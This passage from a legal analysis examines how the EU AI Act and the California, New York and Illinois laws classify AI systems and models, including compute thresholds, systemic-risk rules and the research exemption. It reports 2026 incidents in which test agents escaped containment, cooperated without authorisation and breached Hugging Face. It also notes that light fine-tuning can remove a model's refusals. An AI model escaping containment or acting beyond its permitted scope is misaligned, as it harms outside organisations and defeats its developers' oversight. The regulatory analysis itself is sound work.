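Suppose a shop manager has two years of records of daily temperature, *x*, and ice cream sales, *y*. A spreadsheet fits the line *y = a + bx* by choosing the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors, Σ(*y − a − bx*)². The manager then enters tomorrow's forecast temperature and gets a sales prediction.

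Every element except inference is easy to establish. The spreadsheet runs on a machine, calculates the answer without someone specifying it, has an explicit objective (the smallest error) and produces a prediction that can influence how much the manager orders. Inference is harder to establish because a person chose the straight line, although the data determine *a* and *b*. The Commission would probably exclude the spreadsheet, since its examples of systems outside the definition include standard spreadsheets and trivial forecasts of a store's daily sales. However, the forecasts it has in mind just predict an average.

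Whether the spreadsheet counts as an AI system makes little difference to the shop. The Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. But if the same calculation were used to predict whether individual applicants would repay a loan, it could trigger the full set of high-risk duties.

A chatbot built on a large language model is easy to classify as an AI system. The Commission's examples of AI include language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and a virtual assistant that answers employees' questions about documents. The boundary between the model and the rest of the system is less obvious. Sun and colleagues would count only the trained parameters and architecture as the model. On this view, retraining a chatbot changes the model, while giving it a new search tool changes only the system.

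*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) compares the OECD and EU definitions and treats agents based on language models as a subset of AI systems. It adds that one agent can contain several models or even other AI systems. This makes it hard to count the AI systems in a group of agents. If a company uses ten agents that divide up a task, it may have one AI system, ten, or eleven if the group counts as a system in addition to each agent.

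The European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines, published in May 2026, partly address when several AI agents count as one system. If one agent summarises job applications, a second ranks the applicants and a third recommends whom to reject, the draft treats them as a single system because they serve a high-risk purpose together. Otherwise a provider could split a recruitment tool into small parts and claim an exemption for each.

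But this rule is only for deciding whether a system is high-risk, and it depends on what the provider intended. It fits the German wiki poorly, because the agents' unauthorised cooperation there is hard to describe as an intended purpose. The agents were AI systems whether they count as one system or many. The number could matter for reporting, though, because a serious incident has to involve "an AI system", in the singular. A regulator could treat the 18,000 posts as one event in one large system, or as thousands of small malfunctions, none of them serious. The first reading seems more sensible because one developer ran all the agents, but Article 3 does not require it.

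### When the duty concerns the model

The definition of an AI system seems rarely to exclude frontier AI. The agents in all five of the 2026 cases appear to meet it easily. They took in instructions, files and web pages, worked out what to do next, and produced commands or messages that could affect other people's systems. A system does not have to be released to meet the definition, so OpenAI's internal research model became part of an AI system when the company ran it as an agent. Whether such a system is on the market is a separate condition.

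The main exception is a model that is not running, such as a stolen file of weights. The file receives no input and generates no output, so it doesn't meet the definition by itself. Once the thief adds software to run the model, the result is an AI system, though not one the developer built.

Placing duties on a model's provider when incidents occur in a system causes more difficulties, partly because lawmakers have paid much less attention to defining models than systems. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They conclude that the unclear boundary between the two makes it hard to determine who has which obligations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines expressly leave out the difference between AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

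Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show how the boundary between a model and the system built on it can affect who is held responsible and what a remedy covers. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added to the system elicited the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but this remedy applied to the service, and the data may already have been embedded in the model.

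The Hugging Face breach has a similar complication, because OpenAI's test agents used GPT-5.6 Sol without its customer safeguards. If those safeguards were separate software, customers and testers had the same model in different systems under Sun and colleagues' definitions. The incident involved an unreleased system, but part of it came from a model that OpenAI had released. Whether the model provider's duties apply here depends on what the Act means by "general-purpose AI model" and "placing on the market".

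## General-purpose AI models, systemic risk and frontier models

The AI Act places its heaviest model duties, including incident reporting, on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models. Both categories depend mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can calculate this number before training starts, and the result largely determines whether it will ever have to file a report about the model.

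### Estimating training compute

Training compute is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The figure is a total for the whole of training, not a speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for ordinary language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

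P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

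The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overestimates their compute if it uses their full parameter count. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's example models took 370,000 chip-hours on processors that can do 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the provider's best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

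Suppose one developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters and another trains one with 400 billion, both on 15 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Legal category | Threshold | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose AI model | 10²³, as an indication | yes | yes |
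| AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | no, though the Commission could designate it | yes |
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier model | 10²⁶ | no | no |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: safety duties for large-scale AI | 10²⁶ | no | no |

The 400-billion-parameter model falls between the European and American thresholds. If it were on the EU market and caused deaths, its provider could have to report them to the AI Office, but none of the three states would require a report. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

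### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities. The model must display "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems. Recital 97 likewise says the definition should be based on a model's functional characteristics. Neither passage gives a way to measure generality.

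The Commission decided it could not list all the tasks a general-purpose AI model must be able to do, so it used a proxy. Under its guidelines of 18 July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission included text and speech because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

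The proxy can be wrong in both directions, and the Commission allows for that. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it meets both criteria. A model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The compute figure also does not fully match the Act's guidance on size. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. But one of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the compute figure, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on about eleven times as much data.

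The Commission's preliminary threshold was lower, at 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. In the final text, the Commission explains that its earlier examples below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these examples were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

Crossing this line brings duties on documentation and copyright, but not on incident reporting.

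### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the products and services that others build on the model.

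Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

The definition is relative, but the presumption uses a fixed number. The Commission says the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" will move as models improve. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 could therefore fall outside the definition by 2027, even if it is just as dangerous.

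There is also some disagreement about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as one with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. On this reading, a very capable model with little reach and no foreseeable large-scale harm would be outside the category. The Commission instead classifies such a model first and then lets its provider argue for an exception.

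#### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would report 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and explain its method, possibly months before the model existed. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model would not have to notify the Commission, but would have to keep monitoring the model's compute, including after release.

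The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Useful evidence includes actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and data. Promising strong safeguards does not help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

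The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. That could help the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model, who could plausibly argue in late 2026 that a model at 3.6 times the threshold is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

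#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute falls below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, only one of which concerns compute.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3 as a candidate, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper points out that Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. This is a good argument that a specialised model can have the relevant kind of impact. However, the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model, and ESM3 doesn't obviously meet the guidelines' indicative test, which refers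 to language, images or video. The Commission would have to find that ESM3 is exceptionally general despite its specialised subject.

Designation also has a timing problem. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider, so an incident that first draws attention to a small model may happen too early for the Article 55 reporting duty to apply. If a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold and its provider fails to notify the Commission, the duties still start when the model meets the condition, even if the Commission has not noticed. The Commission can also fine the provider.

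### Models that another company modifies

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use compute as the indicator, and the threshold is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

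For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company modifying the model that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, here about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so faces a stricter test than a company that has the figure or can estimate it.

Modifying a model with systemic risk beyond the threshold creates another model with systemic risk, and the modifier takes on the duties that come with it, including incident reporting. The Commission reasons that the original provider, when assessing risk, could not have foreseen such a large change. It acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

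Modifiers that count as providers may remain rare, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute needed for fine-tuning at typically under 1% of that used for the original training. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with an attack. This may greatly increase the risk while leaving the modifier far below one third of the original training compute. The guidelines leave room to treat that modifier as a provider anyway, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more rigidly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they exceed one third. The Commission could fix this weakness without amending the Act, because it lies in the guidance.

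The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. In the Commission's view, everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins is part of that model's lifecycle, so even extensive retraining does not create a new model.

### Frontier models and large frontier developers

The American threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, as do New York and Illinois.

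An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to the California Assembly's analysis. It would also have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. For an original model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is close to the EU's later one-third rule, but SB 1047's threshold did not rise with the original model's training compute.

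SB 53 applies its financial test to the company instead, setting a $500 million revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer". Mayer Brown (2025) points out that affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group can qualify as large. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

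Illinois uses the same revenue threshold, and so now does New York, whose act originally measured developers by their spending on computing power. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very powerful model but sells nothing could count as large under a spending test. The revenue test makes it an ordinary frontier developer, which must report critical safety incidents but is exempt from most of the other duties.

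The 10²⁶ threshold also excludes some well-known developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere had reached it by 30 July 2026, based on outside estimates of training compute. If the estimates are right, neither company is a frontier developer unless it has started training a model that will reach the threshold.

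California's cumulative compute total covers reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It is less clear how this applies to a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model. If the original training run counts towards the start-up's total, the result is a frontier model and the start-up may be a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule would clearly exempt it. A narrower reading of SB 53, in which a developer "trains" a frontier model only by doing most of the training, would better fit the legislature's wish to avoid burdening small companies, but the law contains no equivalent of the one-third rule.

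South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its threshold to AI systems, not models, but still measures the computation used in training. The Act leaves the figure to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

### Where training compute is hard to count

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, though its guidelines list some exclusions. SB 53 has much less detail on what to count.

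| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| original training run | counts | counts |
| later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | counts | counts |
| generating training data that the developer keeps private | counts, including discarded data | not mentioned |
| generating training data that is publicly accessible | need not count | not mentioned |
| training the "parent" model used in distillation | need not count | not mentioned |
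| training a separate model to score answers | need not count | not mentioned |
| safety tests and other evaluations | need not count | not mentioned |

#### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model on those tokens and nine trillion others takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model does not count, so the total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

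If an unrelated company did this, the small model would count as new and would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, however much of the parent's ability it had acquired. This is less certain if the parent's own provider did it. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another, and they treat a provider's later development work as part of the same model's lifecycle. The small model might therefore have the same status as its parent. But the exclusion for parent models applies even if the parent and the model concerned are the same, which suggests that the Commission expects at least some distilled models to be assessed on their own compute.

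#### Heavy reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve models' reasoning and ability to act as agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, as an example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

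Both the EU and California avoid that mistake by including reinforcement learning. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would rise from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the EU's presumption would apply. The 6PD formula alone would not show this, because much of the extra compute goes into generating attempts. The guidelines do not mention those attempts by name, but the compute used to generate them should count because the attempts are private data that the model learns from.

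#### Extra computation at run time

A developer can also improve results without changing the weights, by letting a model reason for longer or by generating many answers and selecting the best. Neither method is training, so neither brings the model closer to a threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model has the same legal status whether it makes one attempt to break into a network or a thousand.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds therefore miss a class of highly capable deployments. It still considers thresholds necessary for finding models that may need closer attention, but not sufficient to govern what happens after training. The criticism is most serious for models just below a threshold. If a model is already above it, the provider has the same duties however long the model runs and must assess the risks continuously. The Commission could respond by designating a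 model below the threshold, but it would have to know how customers were using the model.

#### Systems built from several models

The thresholds apply to one model at a time. If a company merges the weights of two separately trained models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the guidelines require it to add the figures together, and the merged model exceeds 10²⁵. If the company instead runs the two models side by side and has each check the other's output, the combination might be just as capable as the merged model, but neither model exceeds the threshold.

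*Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this problem by including both models and systems in its definition of frontier AI and basing that definition on performance instead of compute. It covers models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad range of tests. This definition would be hard to apply in a criminal or administrative penalty case, because a company could move in or out of it when a competitor released something better.

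### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Defenders of compute thresholds see training compute as a way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, not as a danger in itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that it is currently the most suitable metric for this purpose because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, also considers it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks.

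An advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can learn about a planned 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run before it starts, whereas a capability test requires a finished or nearly finished model. Capability tests have also been harder to turn into a legal rule. *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring generality across four areas of cognition, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning. This is closer to what Article 3(63) describes, but takes much more work than estimating compute by multiplying three numbers.

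Critics think the correlation between compute and risk is too weak and is getting weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, and distillation and run-time computation weaken the link further. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, doubts that training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for a model's level of risk. ESM3 illustrates why it may not be necessary, since the concern about that model comes from its subject matter, not its size. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

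The two sides disagree more about a threshold's purpose than about its accuracy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53 became law, recommends against using training compute alone. It finds that compute is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, but that it may work well as a simple initial filter. The AI Act is closer to that recommendation than the state laws are, since providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. California's definition has no such flexibility, regardless of a model's test results.

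The filter argument is strong for duties that must begin before release, such as planning evaluations and securing the weights, but weaker for incident reporting. Once a model has contributed to someone's death, a regulator no longer needs a proxy to tell whether the model could be dangerous. Lawmakers may still want to spare small developers the cost of a reporting system, but that is a separate argument from the need for a proxy.

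Verification also has not worked as well in practice as the defence of compute assumes. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute. Outsiders can verify compute in principle, but that is of limited use if no authority does.

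The 2026 agent incidents provide little evidence against the thresholds. They involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the developers most likely to exceed every threshold discussed here. If no one was required to report those incidents, the models' release status and the kind of harm caused are more likely reasons than the thresholds.

### Whether the thresholds have changed

As of early December 2026, the EU's 10²⁵ compute threshold appears unchanged since the AI Act became law. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have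 made designation easier to use. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus did not change the timetable for the systemic-risk duties, according to the National Law Review.

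It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. As more developers exceed 10²⁵, the threshold no longer identifies only the most advanced models, so the Act's relative definition favours raising it. But as algorithms improve, a model below 10²⁵ can do what once required much more compute, which favours lowering it. A higher threshold would mean that fewer providers had to report incidents, even if the models no longer covered were more capable than those the Act covered in 2024. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts, so that the threshold does not depend on occasional political decisions.

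The American figure of 10²⁶ has not changed either. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the figure in its annual review, but only the legislature can amend it.

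## Placing on the market and the exemption for research and testing

The AI Act's duties generally begin when someone supplies a model or system for use in the EU, and research and testing before that point are exempt. A model that exceeds every compute threshold can therefore still fall outside the Act. Some lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether this exemption covers the 2026 tests in which agents attacked real organisations.

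### How the provisions fit together

The main rules are in Articles 2 and 3 of the consolidated text in Eduverse.

| Provision | Rule | AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | the Act applies to providers that take one of these steps in the EU | placing on the market or putting into service | placing on the market only |
| Article 3(9) and (10) | "placing on the market" is the first commercial supply for distribution or use on the EU market, paid or free | yes | yes |
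| Article 3(11) | "putting into service" is supply for first use, to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU | yes | no |
| Article 2(6) | exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research | yes | yes |
| Article 2(8) | exempts research, testing and development before either step, except testing in real-world conditions | yes | yes |
| Article 3(57) | defines testing in real-world conditions | yes | no |
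| Article 3(63), last clause | excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | no | yes |

If a laboratory in California trains a general-purpose AI model and then offers it to European customers over the internet, that offer is the first supply on the EU market. The laboratory becomes the model's provider and the Act applies, even if the laboratory has no European office and charges nothing. Before that offer, the model is outside the Act because the laboratory is not yet a provider, the model is not legally a general-purpose AI model while the laboratory uses it for research, development or prototyping, and Article 2(8) exempts the testing itself.

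Each of these rules can separately prevent a regulator from acting. Even if the exemption in Article 2(8) ends, for example, the model duties apply only if the developer has also placed the model on the market.

Under the Act, only an AI system, not a model, can be "put into service". If the laboratory builds a coding assistant on its model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin, it puts the assistant into service for its own use in the EU. The Article 55 reporting duty, which concerns the model, therefore applies only if the engineers' use of the assistant counts as placing the model on the market.

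### A provider's own use of its model

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission reads the recital the same way in its FAQ, which gives internal use that fails either condition as an example of placing on the market.

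Using an agent to write up the minutes of staff meetings is probably a purely internal process, but using one to screen job applicants is not, because it affects their rights. Using an agent to write the code for a commercial chatbot is harder to classify, but it is arguably essential to a service that the company sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A company in that position would struggle to argue that its coding agents were inessential.

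The recital then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the exception for internal processes does not apply to these models. It could also mean only that they cannot be excused from duties that already apply to them, which would add nothing for a model that is not on the market. The first reading seems better, because the sentence comes directly after the exception and would otherwise have little effect. But recitals have limited force, since EU courts use them to interpret a law's articles, not to depart from those articles.

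The most detailed analysis of these rules is a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, first published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act can cover models that only a developer's own staff use, in three steps:

1. Frontier companies usually give their staff a model as part of a system, with the tools and permissions it needs to do useful work.
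2. Making that system available to staff in the EU puts it into service for the provider's own use.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market.

Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than a second one, that giving a model to one's own staff counts as "placing on the market" because they use it for business. The second argument fits the Commission's examples, but it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Pistillo also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models would have the odd result that the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

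Both arguments have a geographic limit. Own use has to be "in the Union", so a laboratory that lets only its San Francisco staff use a model may not have put any system into service under the Act. Article 2(1)(c) does cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output, such as research results that a laboratory shares with its Paris office, but it refers only to AI systems, not models. A company could perhaps avoid the Act's model duties for its most capable model by not giving European staff access to it, although Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

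### AI built for scientific research

Article 2(8) covers research on an AI system or model. Article 2(6) covers AI that exists to do research, and its exemption continues after the system is in use. A laboratory might try to rely on Article 2(6) for an agent that helps design the next model.

Pistillo thinks this would rarely work. The exemption covers only AI that the developer built "specifically" for scientific research and uses for that "sole purpose", which rules out a general model that the company also sells. Recital 25 separately mentions "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system reaches the market or goes into service.

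The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the behaviour would be scientific research. Developing a system that finds ways to use computer chips more efficiently in commercial training would be product-oriented research.

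The analogy is useful but doesn't settle the matter. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that basic findings often end up in products. The internal research model in the Hugging Face breach is a difficult case because OpenAI never intended to release it, but tested it alongside a commercial model for skills that matter to commercial models. If REACH's requirement of controlled conditions also applied, the test's failed containment would count against an exemption.

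### The dispute over escaped agents

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides of the question from that report.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is as follows:

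1. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service.
2. The agents were being tested, and their models had not yet reached the EU market.
3. An escape does not put an agent into service. Scannell calls the opposite view "a bit of a stretch".
4. The Act therefore does not apply to the tests, including the escapes.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave a different account:

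1. The Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase.
2. An agent that escapes its test environment is no longer protected by that policy.
3. If the escape affects the EU market, the Act "becomes enforceable".
4. The Hugging Face breach had such an effect, so the Commission can act.

Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the breach affected customers in the EU. It also reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

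Scannell's third step is strong because both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" require a supply, which ordinarily means giving somebody something to use. Hugging Face was attacked, but it was not given a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation and thinks that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions. Gori adds that EU product liability law lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. But he asks whether it should be enough for an AI company not to have wanted the harm, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

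The second step is weaker, because it's false for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe. Scannell's argument therefore covers at most part of the breach.

The official's argument has the opposite weakness. It gives a reason the exemption might end, but not a reason the Act would then apply to a model that nobody had supplied. Article 2(1) lists supply and use, not harmful effects. The closest provision covers output used in the EU, but the victim of a break-in does not "use" the intruder's commands in any ordinary sense. By contrast, the research exclusion in the Council of Europe convention expressly depends on whether testing could interfere with human rights.

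The best argument for the Commission's position rests on the exemption's purpose. A test in a closed environment poses little danger to outsiders, which is a good reason to exempt it, but that reason disappears when containment fails. This supports a narrow reading of the exemption. It gives less support to the claim that an escape is a kind of supply, and a court would have to accept something close to that claim before applying the model duties to a model that had never been released.

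### Whether an escape is a real-world test

The Commission could also argue that an escape turns an exempt test into testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. The definition in Article 3(57) makes this argument difficult.

| Part of the definition | Does an accidental escape meet it? |
|---|---|
| temporary testing of an AI system | probably |
| for its intended purpose | doubtful; OpenAI wanted its agents to attack software, but not Hugging Face |
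| outside a laboratory or simulated environment | yes |
| with the aim of gathering reliable data | not for anything that happened outside |
| and of checking that the system complies with the Act | no |

The last two parts depend on what the tester is trying to do. A developer that believes its agents are contained isn't trying to learn anything from their behaviour on a stranger's server. AISI's test comes closer to meeting the definition, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. But AISI was measuring the models' abilities, not their compliance with EU law.

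This reading favours careless developers, because a company loses the exemption if it plans a real-world trial to check its compliance but keeps it if it accidentally lets an agent escape. A court could avoid this result by giving "real world conditions" in Article 2(8) its everyday meaning, but the phrase differs from the defined term in Article 3(57) only by a hyphen, and the Article 3 definitions apply to the whole Act.

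Even if the Commission won this point, it might gain little. Article 3(57) concerns systems, and the exclusion of research models in Article 3(63) makes no exception for real-world testing. An unreleased research model would still not be a general-purpose AI model, so its developer would have no duty under Article 55 to report what the model did.

Under Article 3(57), real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60, which deal with supervised test schemes and trials of high-risk systems. The Commission could also argue that a test that breaks those conditions does count, but breaking them is not automatically enough, because the test would still have to involve a supply.

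### Duties across a model's life cycle

More broadly, the Commission holds that some duties begin long before release. Under its 2025 guidelines, the provider of a model with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce that risk from the start of the main training run, and check more thoroughly before key decisions. Asked about the 2026 incidents, the Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model" and cover possible loss of control.

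The best evidence for this position is that the duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk can apply before training starts. Lawmakers therefore wanted at least one duty to apply before a model reaches the market.

Continuous duties during development are still hard to reconcile with an Act that "does not apply" to development. Two readings seem to reconcile them. On the weaker reading, the duties become binding only when the provider releases the model, but the provider must then be able to show that it managed the risks during development. On the stronger reading, the duties bind a developer from the start of pre-training if it plans to release the model in the EU. If an agent causes serious harm in April and the model comes out in June, the stronger reading could require an incident report in April, while the weaker one might require it only in June, or never.

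Neither version clearly covers a model that the developer never means to release, so for such a model the Commission would have to rely on internal use. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use from the question of what the provider of a covered model must do before releasing it to the public.

The Commission has not explained how it would resolve the conflict. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a Q&A published with the Code of Practice said the AI Office would clarify how the duties apply during development, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The official's later statement that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase could mean either that the duties exist but the Commission has chosen not to enforce them, or that they do not exist until an escape.

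#### The Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily sign and follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its chapter on the most capable models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a recital in which signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. Pistillo cites a more specific measure, under which signatories continue to develop or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

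Kwon and Casper read the Code's commitment on serious incidents as applying throughout the life cycle, even to a model the developer never releases. That reading would help with an incident like the Hugging Face breach. However, they note that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so it can't bring an exempt research model under the Act.

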